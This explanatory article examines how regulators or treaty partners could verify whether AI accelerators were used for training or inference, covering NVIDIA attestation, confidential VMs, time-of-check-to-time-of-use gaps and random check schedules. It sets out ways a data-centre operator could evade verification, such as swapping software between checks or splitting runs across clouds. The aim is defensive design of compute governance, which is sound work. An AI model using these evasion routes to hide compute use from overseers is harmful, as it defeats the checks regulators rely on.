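# Verifying how AI chips were used: what attestation reports and telemetry can and cannot show

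## What has to be verified, and for whom

Verifying AI chip use means establishing, from evidence an outsider has reason to trust, what a known set of chips computed over a stated period. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors for the large matrix calculations that AI models consist of. A common example is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. A regulator may need to know whether a company trained a model above a legal size. A state may refuse to limit its own AI development unless it can check that a rival does the same, and a cloud company may want to know what its customers run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists outsiders' ability to check claims about the use of computing resources, down to specific training runs, as one condition for integrating large-scale AI computing safely into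 society.

The same accelerator can do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, software adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model computes an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how every parameter should change to improve that output. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, and needs only forward passes.

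An attestation report is one kind of evidence from the chip. The chip, called the attester, signs the report with its own cryptographic key. The report lists measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the chip's firmware and settings at one moment. The verifier is whoever checks the report on behalf of a regulator, treaty partner or customer. The verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that the manufacturer or software developer publishes for known versions. If the measurements match a combination that the verifier has approved, the chip is in an accepted state. This doesn't show what the chip was used for, because a chip with approved firmware can either train a model or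 serve one.

Telemetry, meaning readings of a chip's activity over time, gives more direct evidence of the work the chip did. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine kinds of readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and its host computer. These readings don't directly reveal a model's parameters or training data, so companies are more likely to share them. A verifier can trust the readings only as much as it trusts the path by which they reach it.

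### Counting operations

Rules on AI training usually measure it in floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications. For a language model the total follows from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run, D:

- training takes about 6 × N × D operations;
- inference takes about 2 × N operations for each token.

In a forward pass, each of a model's N parameters is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations per token. Rahman and Tajdari note that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which adds 4N. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) give the training formula and apply it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for a total of about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The approximation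 suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and requires the model to be large relative to the length of text it processes at once.

The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware side:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips achieve in practice. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 H100-hours. At a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

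A verifier who knows only a total of this kind cannot tell what the operations were for. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 10^25 operations, and so does using the same model to serve 50 trillion tokens to customers.

### The rules that raise the problem

The European Union has the most prominent threshold in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The provider must notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August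 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The threshold may change, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. He also reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

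The United States set a higher threshold in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. Executive Order 14148 revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Treaty proposals go further than reporting. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would monitor training above certain thresholds, and restrict or prohibit it, while leaving inference unrestricted. Compliance would therefore depend on whether the chips were used for training or inference. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations is lawful in the EU if the provider meets the duties that follow, but the run itself could violate the proposed agreement.

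*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU act, the American order and the voluntary British arrangements, and found that all of them relied on figures self-reported by developers and that none had set up an independent technical way to confirm them. The Commission lets providers choose their own estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) reported on an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute use.

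### A fleet that declares inference only

Suppose that an operator, the company that runs a data centre and controls its software, has 16,384 H100-class accelerators. It declares that for a reporting period of 90 days the fleet did nothing but inference. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second per chip (the H100 figure, rounded) and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the fleet's capacity over the period is

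16,384 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 operations.

| Amount of computation | Operations | Share of the fleet's 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet capacity at 40% utilisation | 5.1 × 10^25 | 100% |
| A training run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 20% |
| A training run at the former US reporting line | 10^26 | 196% |
| The difference between 40% and 50% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^25 | 25% |

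About a fifth of the fleet's hours would therefore be enough for a run at the EU threshold. The operator could use every chip for just under 18 days, or set aside about 3,200 chips for the full 90 days and let the remaining 13,000 or so serve customers as declared. At this utilisation, the fleet could not complete a run at the old American threshold within the period.

The last row of the table poses a problem for a verifier. The Commission's own worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which is at least as plausible as 40%. If the operator achieves 50% but reports 40%, the unreported difference is larger than the whole hidden run. The total also depends on number format, because the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, and accelerators generally run low-precision arithmetic faster. The 5.1 × 10^25 figure is therefore an estimate under stated assumptions, not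 a physical limit.

### Three questions about the declaration

To accept or reject the operator's declaration, a verifier has to answer three separate questions:

1. Did the chips do training or inference?
2. Which job did each chip work on, and for whom?
3. Did the accepted state last through the whole period?

Training has backward passes and inference has none, but even a perfect detector of backward passes would not always show whether a chip's work legally counts as training compute. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated the data as part of the model's training compute. This includes discarded data, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. An operator could therefore run only forward passes, declare "inference only" in good faith, and still add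 to a model's training total. The Commission also leaves out some compute that does involve backward passes, such as the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's outputs, and other auxiliary models.

Purpose therefore matters, and so does job membership, meaning which accelerators worked together on one computation and for whom. Suppose the verifier finds that 3,200 chips spent 90 days in training mode. With the same number of chip-hours, they may have produced one model at the EU threshold or fine-tuned thousands of small models for unrelated customers, all far below it. O'Gara and colleagues make the related point that knowing which accelerators are connected for a training run helps an outsider check claims about its size. The EU's threshold is also cumulative for each model, so any part of a run done in another data centre before or after the 90 days would count.

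Persistence means that the accepted state held between checks as well as during them, and other evidence depends on it. If the approved software includes the program that logs jobs or forwards telemetry, its records are useful as evidence only for the hours when that program ran unaltered. If the verifier collects an attestation report from every chip once a month, the gaps between reports last about 30 days, and the hidden run needs fewer than 18 days. The operator could load different software after one check, finish the run, and restore the approved versions before the next.

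*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task differently, into checking declared uses and searching for undeclared ones. The search covers both unexplained use of known data centres and data centres that nobody has disclosed. For known data centres, the paper discusses compute accounting, which means showing that the declared workloads add up to everything the chips could have done. In the example, the inference is the declared use, and a concealed run would be an undeclared use of a known site. The paper's scope, thousands of accelerators over several months, fits the example well.

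### Who might misreport

The answers depend on who has a motive to falsify the evidence and what that party controls.

A tenant rents accelerators from the operator and controls only its own programs, not the host operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers). It can still make a training program behave like inference, or split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching such a split depends on every cloud company correctly classifying the work on its own chips. The operator is normally the verifier's ally against a tenant, and its records give it useful information. Ansari rates the records that cloud companies already keep for billing and operations, such as chip-hours, accelerator types and power draw, as usable today, though each company's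 records cover only its own cloud and do not cover firms that own their hardware. If a tenant secretly trained on 3,200 of the 16,384 chips, the operator would unknowingly make a false declaration.

When the operator itself is the suspect, the verifier can no longer rely on its help. The operator controls the full software stack, decides which job runs where, and has physical possession of the machines. It can stop the collection of telemetry, alter the readings, or send invented ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware mechanism prevents all three, and their results hold for an operator only if one does. A record that is good evidence against a tenant can be worth very little against an operator, because the operator produces the record.

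A state can do more than a company to defeat verification. It may be able to compel operators and their staff to cooperate, pay for physical attacks on the chips, or influence the firms that supply them. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by such attackers as an open problem. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for evidence from the chip itself. They concluded in 2025 that technical checks on or beside the chips would probably remain possible to circumvent until research made substantial progress. Ansari argues for hardware on which a break leaves traces, a more modest standard than unbreakable hardware and one comparable to how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear commitments.

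Confidentiality limits what the verifier can inspect, whichever of these parties it is checking. The simplest method would be to copy and inspect every program, model and dataset on the fleet, but few companies would accept that from a regulator, and no state would accept it from a rival that might steal the model. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only methods that could keep models, data and code secret. Unlike the operator in the example, a state can also use the 16,384 declared chips exactly as declared and train the model in a data centre that it never declared.

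## What a valid attestation report proves

A verifier can begin with attestation reports for the chips that an operator declares. NVIDIA designed these reports for confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that let a customer run a program on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read or alter the program. The customer checks the report before sending any data, to make sure that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured. The customer doesn't need the report to identify the program, because it chose the program itself. In the example of the inference-only fleet, however, the party under suspicion chose the program, and the verifier has to find out what it was.

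### One attestation, step by step

Take one H100 from the fleet of 16,384. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on the H100 describes the procedure, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out further details by experiment at IBM Research and Ohio State University. It runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses. Every chip has a different one. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and, according to the white paper, destroys all other copies of the private key.
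2. At each full reset, the chip derives a second pair of keys, the attestation key, by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. If that firmware changes, so does the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the new key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements about whom or what a key belongs to. The chain leads from the attestation key through the device key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The chip supplies two of the five. The other three come from the driver, the software through which the host computer operates the GPU. Because an operator could tamper with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
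4. The verifier sends a nonce of at least 128 random bits, and the chip includes it in the report.
5. The chip fills in 64 records, each with room for the hash of one component, and adds a block of data that identifies its driver and firmware versions. It signs the whole report with the attestation key.
6. The verifier uses the version numbers to download two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA. One file covers the driver, the other the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the card. The verifier then compares the records with the permitted values.
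7. If the signatures, nonce and measurements all check out, the chip passes. Most customers leave the comparison to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the result. The customer then applies its own policy and decides whether to use the chip.

A valid report is strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip produced it after the verifier's request, and that the chip had loaded firmware that NVIDIA published. To forge such a report, an operator would have to extract a key from the chip or exploit a flaw in the firmware or the verification process.

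All of this depends on NVIDIA, which installs the keys, publishes the reference values and usually runs the checking service. Intel (2026) documents a way to compare a report with the reference values on a local server, but that server still gets the values and revocation data from NVIDIA. This dependence matters little to a regulator that trusts NVIDIA, but a state that distrusts either NVIDIA or the government with jurisdiction over it gains almost nothing by doing the comparison itself.

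### What the published claims contain

After the check, the verifier receives a list of claims about the chip. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 for each GPU. Most of them concern the check itself, for example whether the verifier could read the report and whether each signature was valid. The claims about the chip are:

- its hardware model and a unique device identifier;
- its driver and VBIOS versions;
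- whether the measurements match the reference values;
- whether the nonce matches;
- whether secure boot is on, so that the chip starts only firmware with a valid signature;
- whether debugging facilities are on.

None of the three versions of the list includes a claim that records how busy the chip was, how long it had been running, which program it executed or which job it belonged to. An optional claim in version 3.0 identifies the chip's interfaces to NVSwitches, the components that connect GPUs to one another. This describes the wiring but not how the chips were used, since two chips on the same switch may be working on one model or for two unrelated customers.

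A user of NVIDIA's developer forum asked, in a post titled *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether the report could identify the process, container or model that was running at a given time. A verifier would want exactly this information, but none of the published claims would provide it.

The omission fits the purpose of confidential computing, which is to hide a customer's work from the machine's owner. In full confidential mode the H100 disables its performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing. According to NVIDIA, the chip also limits remote-management tools to anonymous information about the card's health. To get the signed report, a verifier therefore gives up some of the activity readings that bear more directly on how the chip was used.

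### What the numbered measurements cover

The 64 records might still contain information about use that the summary claims leave out. The documentation of NVIDIA's reference-value service lists six kinds of measured component: fixed hardware settings, firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware after start-up, "runtime / dynamic states", the low-level code that the driver loads onto the chip, and signed proprietary data. The runtime states seem the most likely to reflect use, but a measurement is useful only if the verifier has a reference value to compare it with. NVIDIA generates its reference values when it builds a driver or VBIOS, so it can't have prepared one for a training script that a customer writes later.

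It is harder to find out what any single record covers. The sample file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* marks entries called "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1" as inactive, and the names don't identify a component. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table of what each measurement number stands for on one of its network cards, the ConnectX-8, starting with the firmware version at number 1. A similar table for GPUs would let a verifier judge which settings an operator could change without causing a mismatch.

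Despite its name, a matching "driver" measurement does not show that the driver on the host is unaltered. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they modified and loaded the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the host's operating system. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, along with the VBIOS and fuses, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

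Gu and colleagues tried to find out how much of the system an outsider can check. They used a server with eight H100s but assigned only one to a confidential virtual machine, because their host did not support more than one. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted the driver's exchanges with the chip, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks. This let them recover the certificate chain, the layout of the attestation report, and the full list of session keys that protect traffic between the CPU and GPU.

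Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the chip performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk names one and the company's patents name the other. They also scanned the 16 MB of address space through which the host reads the chip's control registers. Confidential mode reduced the share of fields with a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still leaves 1,042 readable fields, and they called on NVIDIA to disclose what those fields do. Large parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU, are closed-source, so they marked the protection of its traffic as unknown.

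The researchers also found weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. On one channel between the driver and the chip, the contents of commands are encrypted but the data used to manage them is not. A hostile host could alter that data and perhaps make commands run out of order, twice or not at all. A chip with this weakness would still pass attestation, because its firmware is exactly what NVIDIA published. A matching hash identifies the firmware, but a verifier needs separate evidence that the firmware does what NVIDIA describes.

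### Adding the software that was launched

A confidential virtual machine supplies much of what the GPU report lacks. This is a virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read and whose starting software the CPU measures. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested the combination on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and H100s. CENSUS, a security company, identified these fields of the Intel report as critical:

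- a measurement of the Intel module that isolates the virtual machine;
- a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, typically its firmware;
- four registers that accumulate measurements while the virtual machine starts and runs;
- 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in itself, usually with a nonce or a hash.

The registers work by chaining hashes. When a new component loads, the CPU updates the register like this:

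new value = hash(old value followed by the component's measurement)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads later can add an entry but can't remove one. A verifier who knows what should have loaded, and in what order, can calculate the expected final value.

CENSUS tried this calculation with a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image, bundling its kernel, start-up files and boot settings into a single file and launching that file on Google Cloud. The register that CENSUS singles out as the clearest case matched its expected value exactly. CENSUS didn't precompute another register, which varies more between boots. It also found no public way to rebuild Intel's isolation module and confirm its hash, so the verifier has to trust that value.

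The virtual machine's report can cover the GPU driver, which the GPU's own report leaves out. CENSUS notes that this requires an extra mechanism on the CPU side, such as one that checks every block of the system disk against a known hash. Without that mechanism, a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between CPU and GPU, and the GPU's report would still be valid.

Two manufacturers sign the two reports with unrelated keys, so the verifier also needs a link between them. Otherwise an operator could present an approved virtual machine on one server together with a GPU from another. CENSUS built the link as follows:

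1. The verifier sends a nonce to a small server program inside the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a fresh key and certificate. It places the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the 64 free bytes of the CPU report.
3. The verifier checks the CPU report, including its software measurements.
4. The verifier opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate. It now knows that it is talking to the virtual machine that produced the report.
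5. Over this connection, the program attests the GPU and returns the result.

In this design the program, not the verifier, creates the nonce for the GPU. The verifier therefore relies on the program to request a fresh report from the GPU that the virtual machine is using. That is reasonable only if the program is part of the measured software and the verifier has examined it.

CENSUS built its own link because Intel's joint service did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025. Intel's June 2026 documentation recommends that service over checking the GPU alone. Intel's server verifies the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results into one signed token covering up to eight GPUs. Because Intel allows the GPU's server to be local or remote, a joint token alone does not show that the CPU and GPUs belong to one machine. The measured software still has to establish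 that.

A verifier also needs to check the details behind the overall result. In Intel's own sample token, the GPUs pass, but the CPU platform is marked "OutOfDate" and six security advisories apply to it. This is serious for the GPU too, because the virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite many published flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions of the virtual machine technology. Researchers have also published physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware, and NVIDIA says its design is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

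### An image that can only run inference

Suppose the operator agrees to run a single software image on the whole fleet. The image contains an operating system, a GPU driver and an inference server, but no code that can perform a backward pass. It offers no remote login and no way to start another program. Before the reporting period, the developer publishes the source code and the resulting measurement in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Anyone can then study the code, build the image and check that its measurement matches the published one.

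Parts of this arrangement already exist in commercial products. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a workload image with a fixed hash, encrypted model files, and no remote login, command execution or administrator's shell. NVIDIA's documentation for confidential containers describes a program inside the virtual machine that enforces an unchangeable policy, which prevents the host from running unauthorised commands there. Both are meant to protect customers from the host, but a verifier could use the same restrictions to limit what the operator does with its own machines.

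If a linked pair of reports matches this image, the verifier knows that the software controlling the GPU at that moment can serve a model and has no ordinary means of training one. The verifier doesn't need to see the model's parameters or any customer's request, which fits Baker and colleagues' confidentiality condition. The public log helps protect against an operator who shows the verifier one version of the code and runs another, because the report would then contain a measurement that is missing from the log or that the log links to different code.

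The conclusion depends on how well somebody inspected the image. An inference server has to load model files from outside, and if the file format can carry executable code, the operator can bring in a training program disguised as a model. The operator may also be able to run training code if the server compiles new GPU code on request or has an exploitable bug. Inference software changes often, and each update to the fleet would require a new log entry and a new inspection to rule out these problems.

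Even a flawless image does not resolve the legal difficulty over synthetic data, because the operator could use the image to generate data that counts towards another model's training compute.

The method also suits only some operators. A company that serves its own models can put one image on all its machines, but a cloud company whose customers run their own programs can do this only on machines it sets aside for this purpose.

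### Launched code and later use

A report proves much less when the measured image is general-purpose. For example, an image might contain Linux, Python and a neural network library. The CPU measures all of it at launch, and every hash matches. If the operator later sends the machine a training script over the network, the launch measurements don't change. They would be the same if the operator had sent a script that answers customers' questions.

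*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how confidential mode affects performance and does not test attestation, but it describes both training and inference on the same confidential server. The server had eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips and was used to serve models with two common inference programs and to train others with a training library. The paper lists one GPU driver version and one operating system for all these runs. A GPU report from that server would have given the same chip model, firmware and security settings during training as during inference.

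Asad and Grunseid's measurements also show that confidential mode would not deter a hidden training run. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed, and training on all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. In the example fleet, confidential mode would lengthen a run at the EU threshold using every chip from just under 18 days to about 20. This estimate is rough because they did not measure traffic between servers, which a run on thousands of chips would need.

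An operator could narrow the gap by recording which programs run after launch. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash program files before they run and add the hashes to a measurement register. The verifier would then receive a list of programs as well as the starting image. In Intel's sample token, the last of the four registers is all zeros, so no software had added an entry to it. A list of programs would still be limited, because Python might appear on it as one approved program whatever instructions it then received over the network. The verifier would have to know that the image refuses every script without an approved hash, and such an image is already close to the fixed one described above.

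### Why a sound chip can fail

A failed report doesn't prove tampering. An NVIDIA advisory describes one harmless cause. Some GPUs of the H100's generation can repair faulty memory by programming fuses on the chip to permanently switch off the affected channels. Attestation measures the resulting hardware configuration. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't account for this change, so the repaired chip fails with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and recommends an upgrade.

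Failures can also come from the checking process. NVIDIA's service rejects a report if it can't find reference values for the driver version, and Intel's joint service returns no token at all if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. In one of Intel's examples, a server's first GPU passes and its second fails because the versions in the reference files don't match those on the chip. The server then fails overall.

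A verifier of 16,384 chips should therefore expect some failures from an honest operator. If one chip in a thousand had a repaired memory channel and an old driver, a single check of the fleet would produce about 16 failures. The advisory suggests having the operator install a newer driver, then attesting the chip with the same device identifier again. A chip whose only fault was the memory repair should then pass. Without this second test, an operator could explain away any mismatch as a repair. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims gave the numbers of the mismatched records, which could help an investigator, but version 3.0 omits them.

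According to the white paper, NVIDIA's service can apply a policy that accepts known mismatches. A verifier who relies on an overall passing result has to know which mismatches it accepts.

### Reading a valid report from the example fleet

Suppose the verifier now sends a request to one server in the fleet and receives a valid joint report. The table covers one of the server's eight GPUs, assuming the server runs a general-purpose image that the verifier has approved.

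| Line of the report | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model H100, with a device identifier | This is a particular chip on the operator's list | The chip's job and customer |
| Valid certificates and signature | A genuine NVIDIA chip produced the report | Everything about use |
| Matching nonce | The chip answered after the request | The rest of the period's 2,160 hours |
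| Driver and VBIOS versions, matching measurements | The GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA published | Training or inference, since both use this firmware |
| Secure boot on | The chip starts only signed firmware | Customers' programs, which are not firmware |
| Debugging off | Nobody is using debugging access to the chip | Everything about use |
| Matching launch measurements of the virtual machine | The approved image started | What the operator later gave it to run |
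| Last runtime register at zero | No software has added an entry there | Programs that started without being recorded |
| Matching certificate hash in the CPU report | The approved virtual machine obtained the GPU's report | Which other servers it exchanged data with |

Only the launch measurements could have helped show whether the chips were used for training or inference. They would have supported the operator's declaration if it had launched the inference-only image, though how strongly would depend on the quality of the inspection. The measurements of this image are consistent with either use.

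The report is even less useful for determining which job the chip was working on. If the operator used 3,200 chips for one hidden training run, the verifier would receive valid reports from 400 servers of eight GPUs each, with nothing in them to connect the servers. It would receive the same reports if those chips had served thousands of separate customers. The device identifiers still let the verifier count the chips and notice if one is missing or appears twice.

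A valid attestation report shows that the chip was in the accepted state only at the moment of the check. Intel's sample token expires 300 seconds after issue, which limits how long a recipient should accept it but doesn't require the operator to keep the chip in the same state during that time. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the host's control software can switch a GPU out of confidential mode with a command and a reset.

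## Whether the accepted state lasted through the period

The operator in the example could train using different software between two attestation checks and restore the approved software before the second. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, because the verifier checks the machine and relies on the result later.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has set out how a verifier can tell whether a report is recent. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, or RFC 9334, describes three methods:

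- The machine includes a signed timestamp. This requires a clock that the operator can't adjust, and many protected environments have no clock of their own.
- The verifier sends a nonce, as in the H100 procedure. It then needs only its own clock.
- A distributor broadcasts a new identifier at regular intervals, and every machine puts the latest one into its reports. This spares the verifier from keeping track of a separate nonce for each of 16,384 chips. However, anyone who can delay the broadcasts can pass off an old report as a new one, and the operator controls the data centre's network.

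These methods show when a machine generated a report, but not how long the reported state lasted. The IETF warns that the state might change immediately after the machine generates the report.

The values in a report can also be much older than the signature. A virtual machine's launch measurements date from its start, so a report signed today may contain a value from 60 days ago. RFC 9334 handles this by adding two delays:

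age of a value = time since the verifier sent the nonce + time between measurement and signature

The verifier can time the nonce on its own, but it has to trust the machine about the delay before the signature. A customer about to send private data wants the total age to be small. For a verifier examining a past period, a large total age would be useful if it could be trusted, because it would show that the same virtual machine had been running for 60 days. RFC 9334 also allows claims that give the time or interval of a change.

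### A definition of security between checks

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies the problem in small embedded devices. In one example, a utility attests a city's electricity sensors once per billing cycle. An attacker can load software that falsifies the readings, let it run for most of the cycle, and restore the expected software just before the check. Keeping the schedule secret doesn't necessarily help, because the attacker can watch the channel that carries the request, and malware can erase itself when the request arrives.

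Their definition of security takes the form of a game between the verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier picks a starting time, t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can make the device produce as many reports as it likes.
3. At a later time, t₁, the verifier sends a fresh challenge.
4. The attacker wins if it returns a report that the verifier accepts as proof of the expected memory contents, although the contents were different at some time between t₀ and t₁.

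A method is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. For the example fleet, the verifier would set t₀ to 90 days before t₁. Ordinary attestation does not meet this definition, because an attacker can win by changing the software after t₀ and restoring it before t₁.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose adding a small hardware module to the device that monitors the signals carrying writes to program memory. Whenever something writes there, the module stores the current time in a reserved location. Software can read that location, but any attempt to write to it resets the device. The attestation report covers the location along with the rest of program memory, so an attacker can't alter the stored time without invalidating the report. The verifier accepts a report only if the memory contents match and the last change came before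 t₀.

Malware can't erase itself unnoticed under this design, because erasing is also a write, and writes update the stored time. The module also updates the stored time after every reset, which exposes an attacker who reprograms the device through a cable.

Many small devices have no trustworthy clock, so the researchers also built a version that stores the verifier's challenge instead of the time. After program memory changes, the module replaces the stored value with the challenge from the next genuine request. Suppose the device stores the challenge that the verifier sent on 1 March. If the same value is still there on 30 May, the memory did not change in between. If the value is different, the memory changed after the verifier's last successful check, but the verifier can't determine exactly when. The device must confirm that each request comes from the verifier, because otherwise an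 attacker could restore the expected value by sending an old challenge.

The researchers proved both versions secure under their definition and built them on a Texas Instruments microcontroller design. The version with a clock needed 1.4% more logic and 1.4% more registers than the unmodified chip, while the clockless version needed 3.8% more logic and 4.8% more registers. If a device with this module has had no memory changes since its last good report, it can attest the 32-byte stored value alone, which takes about a tenth of the time it needs for 4 KB of memory.

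### What a GPU server would need

The design works because the device is simple. It has a single processor core and about 64 KB of addressable memory, and it runs code only from program memory. A write to program memory therefore nearly always means that the software has changed.

A GPU server doesn't separate code from data in this way. Programs routinely send new code to the GPU, and on the host computer a Python script is only data until the interpreter runs it. The server also has far more memory. Each H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB, more than a million times as much as the small device. A module that recorded the latest write anywhere in the server's memory would report a very recent change at every check.

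To adapt the design, an engineer would have to decide which parts of the server must stay constant, such as the GPU's firmware and security mode and the host's software image. The hardware would have to detect every change to those parts, and the approved image would have to block all other code. The GPU would also need a trustworthy clock or a way to recognise the verifier's requests, and its signed report would have to include the time or challenge of the last change. The verifier would still have to account for legitimate restarts, because the design treats every reset as a possible change. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware, but a suspect operator possesses the machines.

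In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008) studied ordinary computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of a computer's software. After the computer had loaded and measured a login program, they altered the program to accept wrong passwords, then later restored the original code. The stored measurements stayed the same throughout. As a remedy, the researchers proposed that the processor's memory-management unit intercept writes to measured memory and notify the TPM. They tried this using a hypervisor to imitate the hardware change.

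If the verifier checks a fleet's servers at different times, the operator could hide a training job by moving it to servers that have just passed. Last-change times would expose this. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show that a verifier can conclude that every device in a group was in a valid state from the latest of their last changes until the earliest of the verifier's final requests. If one server last changed on day 3 and another on day 10, and the verifier sends its final requests on day 90, both were in a valid state from day 10 to day 90.

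For 2,048 servers, this common window would be very short, because a single restart on day 89 cuts it to a day. A verifier would do better to keep a separate window for each server and add up the hours each server's window misses. In the example, a hidden run would need about a fifth of all chip-hours, so a few uncovered hours per server would matter little.

### Repeated checks at unpredictable times

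A verifier doesn't need new hardware to check often and at times the operator can't predict. Intel lists single- and multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the newer B200, so attestation reports are available on current accelerators.

Suppose the verifier checks the whole fleet once a day at a random time. If the operator leaves the accepted state for six hours one day, the chance that the check falls within those hours is 6/24, or 25%. If the operator does this on 30 days, the chance that every check misses is 0.75^30, or about 0.02%.

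These figures assume that the operator chooses its six hours without regard to the check. A careful operator would wait until after the day's check, knowing that no other would come before midnight. On three days out of four, the check comes before 6 p.m. and leaves at least six hours without another check. An average of 12 hours remain after each day's check, which adds up to 45 days over the reporting period, and the hidden run needs fewer than 18 days.

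The verifier can remove this advantage by checking at a constant random rate, so that a check is equally likely in every minute regardless of when the last one happened. Let r be the average number of checks per hour and d the length of a departure in hours. If we divide the departure into n short slices, each slice contains a check with probability of about rd/n. The whole departure then escapes with probability

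(1 − rd/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rd) as n grows.

At an average rate of r = 1 check a day, a six-hour departure goes undetected with probability e^(−0.25), or 78%. This is slightly worse for the verifier than the 75% above, because some days now have no check, but the operator no longer gains anything by waiting. Splitting its training into shorter departures doesn't help the operator either, because two departures of lengths d₁ and d₂ both go undetected with probability e^(−r(d₁ + d₂)), which depends only on their total length.

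| Total time outside the accepted state | One check a month | One a week | One a day | One an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 99.9% escape | 99.4% | 95.9% | 36.8% |
| 6 hours | 99.2% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 96.7% | 86.7% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
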